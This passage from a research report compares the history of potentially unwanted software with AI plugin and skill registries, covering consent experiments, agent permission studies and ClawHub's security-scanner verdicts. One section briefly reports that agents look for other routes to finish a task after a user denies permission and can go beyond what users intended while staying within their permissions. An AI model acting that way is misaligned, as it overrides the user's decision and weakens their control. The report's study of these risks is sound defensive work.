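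Perion shrank at about the same time. It reported revenue of $52.1 million for the first quarter of 2015, down 55% from a year earlier. It attributed the fall mainly to spending less on acquiring customers, and said it was moving away from making money from downloads. According to MediaPost's *Perion Reports $219M in Non-GAAP Revenue For 2015*, full-year revenue fell by 44%, and a spokesperson cited changes in the search market. A toolbar company may therefore have lost income because search companies changed their terms, even if no user heeded a warning.

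According to Google (2015), the share of Chrome complaints that were about unwanted software also fell, from 40% before the company introduced new policies to 20% about a year later. In that time Google added the warnings, released the cleanup tool, made sites with unwanted software less likely to appear in search results, and disabled advertisements that led to such software. It also began filtering out advertising space that unwanted programs had inserted into web pages, which cut off some of their income. Because Google made all these changes within about a year, the drop does not show which of them worked.

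The trade in unwanted software continued. In the third quarter of 2015, Perion said part of its software business had grown for the first time in six quarters. McAfee's *Pay-Per-Install Company Deceptively Floods Market with Unwanted Programs* describes WakeNet AB, whose installers McAfee detected more than 1.9 million times between September 2017 and June 2018. WakeNet used fake film players and fake downloads on Windows and Mac computers. McAfee estimated that WakeNet's revenue in one year exceeded that of some of the most widespread ransomware.

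By 2023 Google thought unwanted software on Windows was a small enough problem that it could retire its cleanup tool. *Thank you and goodbye to the Chrome Cleanup Tool* (2023) reports that 0.06% of the scans users ran in February found known unwanted software, and that such software by then accounted for around 3% of complaints. Google attributed much of the improvement to blocking by Safe Browsing and antivirus programs.

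These figures are good evidence of a large fall in the programs Google was looking for. However, Google acknowledged that some unwanted software had moved into browser extensions, which a scan for program files could miss. By the end of 2015, Google had already removed more than 190 deceptive extensions from over 14 million users' devices. Some of the fall on Windows therefore came from unwanted software moving into extensions, which are also one of the ways third parties now reach AI assistants.

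### Android phones and the official store

Phones are a useful comparison because most people get their apps from an official store, much as ChatGPT and Claude users can get plugins from an official directory. Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge (2020), in *How Did That Get In My Phone?*, studied 12 million Android devices from June to September 2019. They used the four-engine test again and found PUPs on 11.1% of devices, malware on 11.2%, and at least one of the two on 18.3%.

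The result depends heavily on how many antivirus engines have to agree that an app is unwanted. The share of devices with an unwanted app was 24.3% when two engines had to agree and 10% when 14 did. Both calculations used the same phones and apps, so disagreement between antivirus companies alone could more than double the estimate.

Google Play accounted for 87% of all installations and 67% of unwanted ones. Only 0.6% of the app files that people installed from Google Play were unwanted, compared with 3.2% from other app stores and 3.8% from web browsers, but it still delivered most of the unwanted apps because so many people used it. Among the other stores, the rate was 0.7% for Amazon's and 11.7% for Huawei's. A plugin directory that rejected most bad submissions could likewise deliver most of the unwanted plugins if it had a very large number of users.

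Restored backups accounted for 4.8% of unwanted installations. Most of these apps were PUPs, and the researchers think many users had seen a warning and decided to keep the app. The antivirus program showed milder and less frequent messages for PUPs than for malware.

Pay-per-install services had a smaller role on phones than on Windows. The two the researchers could identify, ironSource and Digital Turbine, made deals with phone makers and mobile carriers to put their installers on new devices. They accounted for 0.1% of unwanted installations. Even if every installer whose purpose was unclear belonged to a similar scheme, the share would be about 4%, compared with over a quarter of PUP downloads on Windows.

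ironSource also seems to have become more selective. On average, only 0.3% of the apps that its Android installers delivered were unwanted. Kotzias and colleagues contrast this with 81% on Windows, but the earlier figure was the share of ironSource's own signed files that engines had flagged, which is a different measure.

Payment for installations on Android may still be substantial. Edelman, in *Legal and Financial Implications of AppLovin Nonconsensual Installations*, alleges that the advertising company AppLovin places apps on phones without consent. In what he calls a rough calculation, he estimates that AppLovin would earn roughly $300 million if it placed two apps a year on each of about 160 million devices, at $1 per app.

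### Prevalence and the effect of labels

The available figures were produced in different ways, as the table shows. The 54% for 2013 and 2014 is a share of computers, while the 0.06% for 2023 is a share of scans, so the two figures don't establish that PUPs had almost vanished.

| Source | Devices and period | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kotzias and colleagues | Windows computers, 2013–14 | Any program from 915 publishers | 54% of computers |
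| SecurityWeek | Android devices using Google Play and other sources, 2015 | Apps Google considered potentially harmful | About 0.5% of devices |
| Kotzias and colleagues | Android devices, four months of 2019 | PUPs under the four-engine test | 11.1% of devices |
| Google | Scans by Chrome users, February 2023 | Unwanted software known to Google | 0.06% of scans |

The two Android figures differ by a factor of about 20. Some of the difference may be a real increase between 2015 and 2019, but Google also used its own list of harmful apps, which was probably narrower.

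The effect of labels on the prevalence of unwanted software is particularly hard to study because researchers use the same labels to measure it. If antivirus companies flag more programs, measured prevalence rises even when nothing on the computers has changed. It may also fall only because a company drops a label for fear of a lawsuit.

The 2016 study shows that years of labelling had not made PUPs rare, but not how common they would have been without the label. Because its verdicts came from VirusTotal, it also cannot show whether users saw a warning, or whether any warning came before installation.

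Google's changes to Android come closer to testing a warning by itself. Dark Reading's *Android Year In Review* reports that 50% fewer users went ahead with installation after Google added a red icon and an exclamation mark to the message about potentially harmful apps. This suggests that a warning's design matters a great deal, but the figure compares users before and after the change, and the apps they encountered may have changed too. Firmer evidence would require randomly assigning users to different warnings.

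### Whether anyone pays for plugin installations

It is an open question whether AI plugins have anything like the pay-per-install trade, which gave thousands of distributors a reason to get clicks by any means because they were paid for each installation. Without such a trade, plugin authors would have to find users themselves, and intrusive plugins would probably spread more slowly.

Such a trade needs software makers who can earn more from an installation than it costs them. Toolbar makers earned money mainly from advertisements. OpenAI and Anthropic ban these, which should remove that source of income from their directories if the companies enforce the bans. Advertising may be easier to revive on ClawHub, which has no such ban. Data could be another source of income. For example, Urban VPN Proxy sent its users' AI conversations to a data broker, although that does not show that anyone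 was paid to distribute the extension.

Investigators could look for the same traces that exposed the trade on Windows. The services published their prices to attract distributors, and their installers carried codes that identified which distributor to pay. Thomas and colleagues used those codes to count about 2,500 distributor accounts across the four networks. Android also records which app installed each of the others, and researchers used those records to trace unwanted apps to their sources. If host platforms kept similar records for plugins, they could see whether a few installers were responsible for many of the unwanted ones.

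## Experiments on consent to installation

Pay-per-install services paid for a click on "Accept", whether or not the person had understood the offer. The FTC staff report *Monitoring Software on Your PC* (2005) described general agreement that software is spyware only if it is installed without the user's knowledge and consent. But there was no agreement on what sellers must tell users, or how and when, for their consent to be adequate.

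The adware company WhenU insisted that all its users received clear notice and had to accept a licence. But almost three-quarters of the WhenU users who tested their computers at one website did not know they had the program, according to PC Pitstop's *WhenU Awareness, One Year Later*. Visitors to a computer-testing site may not be typical, and in some homes a child may have clicked "Accept". Experiments can rule out such explanations because the researcher knows who clicked and what was on the screen.

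### Licence agreements and short notices

Few people could have learned much from the licence agreements of the time. *Empirical Studies on Software Notices to Inform Policy Makers and Usability Designers* (Grossklags and Good, 2007) examined the 50 most popular programs on Download.com in one week of April 2006. The average licence had 2,752 words and took about 13 minutes to read. The licence for KaZaA, a file-sharing program, had 17,458 words. McAfee's PUP rules accept a licence agreement as a way to obtain consent, but McAfee displayed its own 5,500-word antivirus licence in a window that showed about 50 words at a time.

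The first experiment, *Stopping Spyware at the Gate* (2005), tested short notices with 31 people, who set up computers and decided which of five real programs to install. The programs included spyware that disclosed what it did (Good and Grossklags, *User Choices and Regret*, 2006). People noticed these short notices more often than licences and found them more useful, but the notices had no significant effect on what they installed. Many regretted their choices once they learned what they had agreed to.

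Goldman argued in *Study on User Consent and Spyware* (2005) that these findings, if correct, destroyed many of the assumptions behind anti-spyware regulation. He later acknowledged that Howes had identified possible limitations. The small sample is an important limitation, because an experiment with 31 people spread over three forms of notice could easily have missed a real effect.

A larger experiment did find an effect. For *Noticing Notice*, Good, Grossklags and colleagues (2007) recruited 222 people through a university, nearly all aged 25 or under, and paid them $20 each. Participants went through realistic installation screens for a weather program, a browser toolbar and a file-sharing program. The screens used terms from real products with the brand names removed.

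One group of 64 people saw only the full licence. The other two groups, of about 80 people each, also saw a short summary of its terms, one group before installation and the other immediately afterwards, with a chance to uninstall. In a later survey, everyone read the summaries and answered whether they would install each program. The researchers counted it as regret when someone who had installed a program answered no.

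| Program | Notice | Installed and kept | Regret among those who kept it | Kept and regretted, as a share of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Licence only | 70.3% | 97.8% | 68.8% |
| Weather | Summary before | 29.5% | 69.6% | 20.5% |
| Weather | Summary after | 22.5% | 77.8% | 17.5% |
| Toolbar | Licence only | 90.6% | 37.9% | 34.4% |
| Toolbar | Summary before | 71.8% | 17.9% | 12.8% |
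| Toolbar | Summary after | 67.5% | 13.0% | 8.8% |
| File sharing | Licence only | 85.9% | 81.8% | 70.3% |
| File sharing | Summary before | 30.8% | 66.7% | 20.5% |
| File sharing | Summary after | 23.8% | 52.6% | 12.5% |

Good and colleagues emphasised how much regret remained among people who installed a program despite the summary. The last column, calculated from the other two, is more encouraging. About 69% of the people who saw no summary ended up with a weather program they did not want, compared with about 21% of those who saw one beforehand. Most people still installed the toolbar after seeing a summary, and most of them were content with it, so the summaries did not simply deter people from installing anything.

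The summary before installation mainly affected people who stopped to read it. Those who cancelled the weather program had spent an average of 59 seconds on that screen, while those who installed it had spent about three. When the summary came after installation, even people who kept the program spent about 15 seconds on it. Good and colleagues suggest that people are absorbed in getting through an installation and can take in more once they have finished.

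About half of the people who saw the summary after installing the weather program then removed it. They had already passed a screen showing the full licence, so the same terms changed their decision only when they were summarised.

The experiment is limited because nobody needed the programs for anything. In the 2005 study, people would often install a program they found useful enough, whatever came with it. The missing brand names may also have made the terms seem more important than they would at home. Finally, the researchers wrote the summaries themselves, whereas a seller who earns money from a bundle has little reason to describe it so clearly. In that respect, the summaries were closer to an antivirus company's PUP warning than to a seller's disclosure.

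### How people answer questions about PUPs

People may not read a security company's screens either. ESET's installer makes each customer choose whether to turn on PUP detection. Stavova, Dedkova and colleagues randomly assigned 15 versions of this screen to 748,795 installations from October 2016 to February 2017 (*Experimental large-scale review of attractors for detection of potentially unwanted applications*, 2018).

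The original screen listed "Disable detection" first, and 82.1% of customers turned detection on. Reversing the order of the two options raised this to 88.9%, more than any other change did. Adding the word "Notice" in red, a warning triangle or an example of what a PUP might do made no significant difference.

An average adult would need about 27 seconds to read the original screen, but half of the customers left it within about eight seconds. On the most successful version, only 12% stayed long enough to read the text. The shortest version had 29 words, and 76% of people stayed long enough to read it, yet only 83.2% turned detection on. Staying long enough to read the text therefore made little difference to the choice.

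The experiment is strong evidence about what people click, because it randomly assigned real customers to different screens. It is weaker evidence about PUP warnings, because customers were choosing a general setting rather than deciding about a particular program. The researchers also suspect that vague wording gave people little to act on. ESET had to avoid specific claims about PUPs because of possible legal battles, so legal risk can make a warning less informative even if nobody sues.

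A seller could use the same technique to get more people to accept a bundle. The acceptance rate is a poor measure of informed consent if swapping two buttons changes it by seven percentage points.

### Choices about sharing data with AI assistants

An installer for a video player usually asks for consent once, but an AI assistant may need different data for each task. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people in the United States for *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* and asked them to imagine they were training a personal assistant.

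In 20 situations, each person decided whether the assistant could share data with tools such as a travel-booking service or a bank. For each item of data, they could choose to share it always, only this time, not this time or never. In five of the situations, the assistant also requested data that the task did not need. Every question carried a warning that this could happen.

In total, 97% of participants shared unnecessary data at least once. Fewer than one in five made the appropriate choice, given what the task required, for at least 90% of the data types. Participants shared unnecessary items about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed the items were necessary, and still shared them about 38% of the time when they knew they were not.

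Participants were more careful with sensitive information and withheld their Social Security number in about 46% of cases where a task needed it. The same person can therefore share too much of one kind of data and too little of another.

The study may have made participants more cautious than usual, because it began with questions about privacy and repeated the warning throughout. But the situations were imaginary and no real data was at risk, which may have had the opposite effect.

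Participants' choices were most consistent when the stakes were lowest. About 85% either allowed everything or refused everything for entertainment, and about the same share did so for smart-home devices, compared with between 32% and 44% for shopping, finance and travel. Participants also disagreed most about items such as account credentials and driver's licence numbers, and least about their music listening history. Some of this consistency may reflect indifference, since people who approve every request without reading it also count as consistent.

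Wu and colleagues then tested whether software could make these choices for people. They gave a language model each person's earlier decisions, some demographic details, and views on AI and privacy, and added recommendations based on the choices of similar users. The system correctly predicted 85.1% of 7,563 decisions.

About 69% of those decisions were to share, so a program that approved everything would have been about 69% accurate. With no record of a person's earlier choices, the system was only 66.9% accurate, though it avoided many of that program's wrong approvals. A record of one to four earlier queries raised its accuracy to 77.7%.

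Even with the full record, the system would have approved about 15% of the requests that people wanted to refuse. It could reach 94.4% accuracy by deciding only when its confidence was high, but this covered just 26% of the requests and left the rest to the person. Accuracy averaged 98% for the most predictable fifth of users and 70% for the least predictable fifth.

The test was probably easier than real use. It included only "always" and "never" answers, which left out the cases where people wanted the assistant to ask again. It also seems to have covered only data that the tasks needed. If so, it does not show how the system would handle a plugin that requests more data than it needs. People also overshare, so a system that predicted their choices perfectly would overshare too.

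Another reason not to treat past approvals as preferences is that a system trained on them could learn to imitate users' inattention. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that they had grown less careful and approved familiar prompts without much thought. When they were short of time, they sometimes approved actions without reviewing them at all.

### When the assistant asks for consent

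An assistant can ask for consent at several points. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares three arrangements over 18 actions in a simulated day. Some participants approve or deny every action, others let the assistant handle whatever it judges to fit the request, and a third group sets standing rules at the start. With plugins, the user must first decide whether to install them.

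At installation, a person makes one decision and can still cancel, as in the 2007 experiment. But agreeing to install a skill covers much more than agreeing to install a toolbar. *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (2026) describes it as a standing authorisation that lasts until the user removes the skill. It covers a range of possible actions, because an agent may act differently each time it runs the same skill.

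According to *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), users who install a skill typically approve only copying it, so they see little of the authority they grant. A careful user could read the SKILL.md file first. *Toward User Comprehension Supports for LLM Agent Skill Specifications* (2026) points out that this file has to both instruct the agent and inform the user. If it does not explain what the skill is for and what result to expect, the user may misuse a skill that is not malicious.

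The skill can also change after the user has approved it. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* calls the mismatch between what the user approved and what the skill may later do the "consent gap". The approval applies to the skill by name, not to a particular version, so the skill keeps its original permission even if its author rewrites the instructions.

A person asked for consent at each use can judge a specific action, but may have to do so hundreds of times in a session. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, an agent was running with automatic approval. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the action would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script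 to run. The sample includes only reported problems, so it cannot show how often prompts prevented them.

*Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another way to finish a task after a user denies permission, and that an agent can stay within its permissions while going beyond what the user intended. A series of individually acceptable steps can also add up to something the user would have refused. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) therefore tests an approval screen that links each proposed action to the earlier ones, so that reviewers can see their combined effect.

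Letting software make permission decisions for the user removes most of the interruptions, but the user then depends on whoever runs the software. Wu and colleagues assume that their permission assistant is trustworthy. If a host platform's software decided which competing plugins could receive data, bias would be harder to notice than in a PUP warning, because the user might never see the decisions.

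### Whether notice can produce informed consent

The 2007 experiment is the best evidence for better notices, because a few plain sentences prevented most of the installations that people would have regretted. In the 2005 study, people choosing between two similar programs preferred the one they believed to be less invasive. Plugin directories often list several products for the same job, so a short, standard summary of the data each one takes could help people compare them. It would have to be specific, because the 2005 study also found that vague notices could make a program seem safer than it was.

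The results for notices after installation suggest that a host platform could also let a person try a plugin, then show what data it had received and offer to uninstall it. Good and colleagues similarly proposed that the computer delay the final installation of ordinary software until the user had seen the consequences. A trial would work less well for a connector, whose provider may keep the data.

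The case against relying on notices is that many people do not read them, and some who do go ahead anyway. ESET's customers responded to the order of the options much more than to the explanation. Wu's participants shared unnecessary data despite repeated warnings, and sometimes after identifying it as unnecessary. Good and colleagues supported stricter consent rules for spyware, but warned that prominent notices about everything would probably make notices less effective where the risks were greatest.

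Both arguments fit the evidence because they apply to different decisions. A short notice can work well when a person makes one decision about a program whose behaviour is known, especially if the notice comes from someone other than the seller. It is much less reliable when the decision recurs many times a day, or when a single approval covers actions that nobody has described. The PUP label was designed for one-time decisions about known programs, while AI plugins often involve repeated or open-ended approvals.

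The experiments therefore support rules that limit data collection by plugins even when the user has agreed to it, such as OpenAI's ban on collecting passwords. These rules also protect people who clicked without reading, but they prevent some exchanges that people would knowingly choose. Grossklags and Good raised this objection to blocking all spyware, and noted that frustrated users often turn off their security software.

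## Security scans of AI plugin registries

Many people approve a plugin without reading about it, so how the registry has already sorted it matters a great deal. ClawHub is the best registry for studying this because its operators have published scan results for nearly all of its public skills. Koc and colleagues analysed the latest versions of 67,453 skills in a snapshot dated May 31, 2026.

### How ClawHub reaches a verdict

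At the time of the snapshot, three scanners examined each new version of a skill:

- **Static analysis** searches the skill's text and code for risky patterns, such as commands that delete files or passwords left in the code. It cannot tell whether the skill's purpose justifies them.
- **VirusTotal**, which the PUP studies also used, is best at recognising known malware. It also checks the reputation of web addresses.
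- **SkillSpector**, which the chipmaker NVIDIA developed, combines fixed rules with a language model. It looks for hidden instructions, excessive powers and behaviour that doesn't match the skill's stated purpose.

According to OpenClaw, an AI agent then weighs the three sets of results, along with the skill's origin and moderation history. This step, called ClawScan, produces a single verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious. OpenClaw uses "clean" to mean that the checks found no reason to block the skill, and "malicious" to mean that the skill is considered unsafe.

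Koc and colleagues say "suspicious" means "review before trusting" and call the class "intentionally broad". The class includes skills with unclear disclosure, excessive authority, risky default settings or conflicting scan results, and skills that could do a lot of damage if something went wrong. SkillSpector's findings are advisory and cannot block a skill by themselves. One skill had 173 such findings, and ClawScan still rated it suspicious.

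The process has since changed, so a skill's rating can change even if its author changes nothing. In June 2026 OpenClaw described VirusTotal's results as "telemetry" that did not replace its own analysis. By July, OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026) listed only SkillSpector and static analysis as the scanners in ClawHub's production setup. In late November OpenClaw's documentation listed SkillSpector and A.I.G, a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent. The documentation also used the four newer results, from "Pass" to "Malicious", instead of the three verdicts.

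### The verdicts on 67,453 skills

The table lists the three verdicts and the share of skills with each verdict that the scanners flagged. A scanner counts as flagging a skill if it rated the skill suspicious or malicious.

| Verdict | Skills | Share of all skills | VirusTotal flagged | Static analysis flagged | SkillSpector flagged | No scanner flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 61.9% | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
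| Suspicious | 25,504 | 37.8% | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 0.3% | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

Of the suspicious skills, 77.2% had no flag from either VirusTotal or static analysis. For most of these, SkillSpector was the only scanner that reported a concern. The middle category therefore depends mainly on a language model's assessment of what a skill could do and how well the skill discloses it.

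The malicious skills show almost the opposite pattern, since VirusTotal flagged most of them and SkillSpector flagged very few. For about a quarter of them, no scanner raised a flag, so ClawScan must have relied on other information, such as where the skill came from.

SkillSpector reported "data exfiltration" for 3.9% of the skills in ClawHub's middle category, "suspicious", and 2.9% of clean ones. The gap was wider for "dangerous code execution", at 5.2% and 0.7%. The "suspicious" label seems to be a weak guide to excessive data collection, partly because skills are often meant to send data elsewhere.

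### How far the scanners agree

At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, just over half of the registry. Of these, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner, and 468 (0.69% of the registry) were flagged by all three.

Koc and colleagues use two statistics to measure agreement. The Jaccard index divides the number of skills that both scanners flagged by the number that either flagged. VirusTotal flagged 5,225 skills, static analysis flagged 4,434, and 586 were on both lists. Together they flagged 5,225 + 4,434 − 586 = 9,073 different skills, so the index is:

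586 / 9,073 = 0.065

Two identical lists would score 1.

The second statistic, Cohen's kappa, also counts the skills that neither scanner flagged, and corrects for chance. VirusTotal and static analysis gave the same answer for 58,966 skills, or 87.42%. That sounds impressive, but both scanners leave most skills alone. If each had flagged the same number of skills at random, they would still have agreed on about 86.70%. Kappa divides the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible:

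(0.8742 − 0.8670) / (1 − 0.8670) = 0.054

A score of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The other two pairs scored 0.045 and 0.082.

The headline figures make the scanners look more independent than they are, because SkillSpector flagged 32,856 skills, nearly half the registry. It flagged 79% of the skills that static analysis flagged, yet the Jaccard index for the two was only 0.104. Their lists differ so much in size that the index could not have exceeded 0.135 even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill on the static list. SkillSpector also accounts for 91% of the skills that only one scanner flagged, so much of the disagreement is between one scanner that flags many skills and two that flag few. The low overlap between VirusTotal and static analysis is stronger evidence of independence, since those two flagged similar numbers of skills.

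Koc and colleagues attribute the disagreement to what each scanner inspects, with VirusTotal looking for malware in bundled files and SkillSpector assessing instructions and authority. This is only partly right, because VirusTotal also reads instructions, and two scanners that read the same instructions can still reach different verdicts. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes a feature, Code Insight, that uses a language model to analyse the whole skill, starting with SKILL.md. This feature is presumably why the published dataset includes skills that VirusTotal rated suspicious although none of its antivirus engines had detected anything.

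Other registries have the same problem. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from Skills.sh, a catalogue that mostly points to skills on the code-hosting site GitHub. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of the skills, but all five flagged only 33. Just one scanner flagged 72% of the 8,402.

### Whether the verdicts are right

These statistics measure agreement, not accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 assigned 99.6% of ClawHub's verdicts, and the published dataset has no human labels to compare them with. SkillSpector also uses a language model, so its agreement with ClawScan may come from shared biases. Koc and colleagues acknowledge this and advise against treating the verdicts as fact.

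The six researchers also have an interest in the paper's results. Two work for the OpenClaw Foundation, which runs the registry, and the other four for NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector. OpenClaw has argued that the scanners' disagreement shows the need for an AI judge like ClawScan. In the documentation for its scanning tool, OpenClaw even says the paper found that such a judge works better than any single scanner. The paper did not test this, and a judge that receives three conflicting reports can still choose the wrong one.

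In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) independently checked ClawHub's scanners against human judgment. Two people with security experience reviewed 180 skills without seeing the scan results. They flagged a skill if they found a specific concern that warranted human review, which is a broader test than whether the skill was malicious.

| ClawHub scanner | Share of the reviewers' flags it found | Share of its own flags the reviewers shared |
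|---|---|---|
| Language-model scanner | 61% | 67% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 51% |
| Static analysis | 22% | 75% |

About a third of the language-model scanner's flags were therefore unnecessary, even by this generous standard. The reviewers would also have flagged roughly 24% of the skills that no scanner flagged. These estimates apply to a pool of 276 skills whose files still matched a copy archived in March 2026, and newer skills may differ. People may also reasonably disagree about what warrants a review.

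The same scanner can perform very differently in different tests. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), Cisco's scanner caught 73 of 80 malicious skills but also flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones. In *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a version of Cisco's scanner that ran locally caught only 6.5% of malicious skills and flagged 0.4% of harmless ones. The tests used different skills and settings, so neither result gives a general error rate.

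Tencent's scanner, which now supplies evidence for ClawHub's audits, varies just as much. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), which introduced a benchmark for such scanners, reports an F1 score above 0.98 for it with the best language models. F1 combines the share of malicious skills caught with the share of flags that are correct, and 1 is perfect. But in one test set in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026), the scanner caught from 9.5% to 72.6% of malicious skills depending on the language model, so a registry could change many verdicts just by changing models.

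A common false alarm occurs when a skill reads its own API key to log in to its own service. A scanner may flag this as credential theft, although many legitimate skills could not work without it. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), which describes a library of skills for researchers, reports that 8 of the 11 skills with a critical finding fit this pattern. The library's developers were judging their own work, but their explanation is plausible.

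### Whether so large a middle category can guide anyone

ClawHub rated about 124 skills suspicious for every one it rated malicious. A person who installed five random skills would have a 91% chance of getting at least one rated suspicious. People who see a warning almost every time they set up an assistant will probably learn to dismiss it, as many do with installation screens.

The size of the category depends heavily on where the registry sets its threshold. ESET's scan found only about eight suspicious skills for every malicious one. The two collections differ, but such a large gap probably comes mostly from different definitions of "suspicious".

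Human reviewers could not easily sort out the middle category either. OpenClaw scans thousands of newly published versions a day. If 2,000 were published in one day and ClawScan rated 37.8% of them suspicious, spending ten minutes on each suspicious version would take 126 hours.

Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of ClawHub's listings had neither a star nor a comment. A registry with so little feedback cannot rely on user ratings the way Malwarebytes does for some PUPs.

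The "suspicious" category may still be useful, because ClawHub gives reasons for the label. A user learns much more from reading that a skill for managing films can also delete them than from the label alone. SkillSpector's risk score, which averaged 59 out of 100 for suspicious skills and 22 for clean ones, could also help to rank the skills so that users can start with the most serious warnings.

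ClawHub's newer "Review" and "Warn" labels partly achieve this. No figures have turned up on how many skills receive each label. If most skills once classed as suspicious are now labelled "Review", "Warn" might be rare enough for people to notice.

Ranking skills by risk would not separate the honest ones from the intrusive ones. The suspicious class includes carelessly programmed skills, powerful but well-described tools, and skills that conceal what they do. Only the last group closely resembles potentially unwanted programs, and an advisory would suit the other two better.

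### The registry authors' comparison with PUAs

Koc and colleagues twice compare tools to potentially unwanted applications (PUAs). The first comparison is about tools that a registry might refuse to carry even though malware scanners find nothing, such as a browser skill that openly promotes getting past websites' bot checks. They note that Microsoft similarly separates PUAs from malware but still acts against some PUAs.

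The browser skill is a poor match for most PUP rules. McAfee's tests of notice, consent and control protect the person who installs the software, but this skill does what its user wants, and any harm falls mainly on the websites it visits. ClawScan also rated it malicious, so the paper's main example of a PUA-like skill is not in the middle category.

The second comparison, in the paper's conclusion, is broader and more convincing. Koc and colleagues describe a middle ground where the same capability may be acceptable or not, depending on who wrote the skill, what it discloses and how much authority it receives. Security companies have faced the same difficulty with PUPs.

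The paper also notes that skills are harder than PUAs to classify consistently, because the evidence about a skill is spread across written instructions, settings, code and connections to other tools. It does not apply PUA criteria to the 25,504 suspicious skills, so it cannot show how many would qualify.

### How many flags survive closer examination

Holzbauer and colleagues suspected that scanners were raising many false alarms because they examined skills in isolation. They collected 238,180 skills from three marketplaces and GitHub. The share flagged by each marketplace's own scanners ranged from 6.0% to a high of 46.8% at ClawHub.

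They then took a random sample of the skills that both Cisco's scanner and a GPT-5.3 analysis had flagged as high-risk. They used a language model to assess, from parts of each skill's GitHub repository such as its documentation and code, whether the skill fitted the project and whether the project itself looked malicious. A skill that handles passwords, for example, is less alarming if it belongs to a password manager.

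Only 15 of the 2,887 combinations of skill and repository (0.52%) remained suspicious. Each check cost about one US cent, so a registry could afford to run them widely.

The result is good evidence that most of these flags did not point to malware, but the exact figure is uncertain. Two researchers inspected 18 of the repositories and considered all of them benign, but with so small a sample, the share of bad repositories could be as high as about 15%. Many skills also matched their repository only loosely. About 72% matched its subject at least moderately, but only about 38% matched its code that well.

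The 0.52% figure also cannot be applied to ClawHub's suspicious skills, because Holzbauer and colleagues left ClawHub out of this step. Its skills had no GitHub repository to examine. A skill can also fit its project and still be intrusive, as adware would in an adware company's repository. The check can show that a skill fits its project, but it does not establish that the skill collects only the data it needs or tells users where the data goes.

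Testing what skills do provides stronger evidence of malice. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used pattern matching and a language model to select 4,287 candidates from 98,380 skills in two other registries. They ran each candidate in an isolated environment with fake passwords and keys, and recorded its network traffic and file access. Of these, 762 behaved in ways that warranted review. Two researchers reviewed them separately, with high agreement (a kappa of 0.89), and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the original collection. The registries removed all 157.

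Liu and colleagues call this a lower bound, because some harmful code may not have run during the test and the first step may have missed other malicious skills. They also found that one actor was behind 54% of the confirmed cases. A registry could therefore remove a large share of malicious skills by acting against a few publishers, though the thousands of suspicious skills may come from much more varied sources.

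Hand checks found a higher rate of malicious skills on ClawHub, which several malware campaigns had targeted. In February 2026, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues scanned 3,984 skills and confirmed that 76 were malicious (*Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, 2026). They work for Snyk, a security company that offers its own skill scanner. They had not reviewed every flagged skill, so the true number was probably higher.

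| Source | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Koc and colleagues | "Suspicious" verdict | 37.8% of 67,453 skills |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | At least one critical finding from a scanner | 13.4% of 3,984 skills |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Malicious on manual review | 1.9% of 3,984 skills |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | Still suspicious after a check of the repository | 0.52% of 2,887 flagged combinations |
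| Koc and colleagues | "Malicious" verdict | 0.3% of 67,453 skills |
| Liu and colleagues | Malicious behaviour confirmed by running the skill | 0.16% of 98,380 skills |

The studies that looked more closely found far fewer malicious skills than the scanners' flags suggest, but the rest were not necessarily harmless. Liu's reviewers had to classify each skill as either malicious or benign. They would have had to call a skill benign if it sent data to an analytics company without telling the user but showed no sign of deliberate abuse.

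## Privacy audits and incident reports on AI plugins

Researchers who audit plugins for privacy look for ones that do their job but handle more data than it requires or send data somewhere users would not expect. They can identify these problems without evidence of bad intent.

### How SkillPrivus audits a skill

In *SkillPrivus*, Fernandez-Espinosa, Ngong and colleagues (2026) describe a tool of the same name that audits a skill in five steps, reading its files without running them. They use it to look for "honest-but-negligent" skills, which perform the advertised task but infer, keep or send more data than the task warrants.

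1. **Screening.** The tool sets aside skills that show no sign of handling information about a person.
2. **Extracting data moves.** A data move is a single operation on one type of information: reading, inferring, saving, sending or deleting it. The tool records the lines that specify each move and, in code, traces back to the statements that supplied the data.
3. **Describing the flow.** This step uses contextual integrity, a theory by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum that defines privacy as information flowing in ways that suit the setting. The tool notes whose data it is, who sends it, who receives it, what kind it is and under what conditions it moves. It adds other details, such as how sensitive the data is.
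4. **Judging the flow.** A language model works out what the skill's description entitles it to do and what is customary for that kind of data, such as health or financial records. It flags a move that goes beyond either, and marks a move as incomplete if the files do not settle the matter.
5. **Writing a Privacy Card.** The tool gives each flagged move a label for the harm it might cause. It then compiles a plain-language card that compares the description with the skill's actual data handling, lists where the data goes and suggests precautions. Each finding points to the lines behind it.

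One of the audited skills answers questions about a person's Chrome browsing history. It has to read the history to do this, so the tool accepted that access. But the skill also copies the whole history to a temporary folder that any program on the computer can read, and never deletes the copy. Nothing leaves the computer, so a scanner that looks for stolen data would find little.

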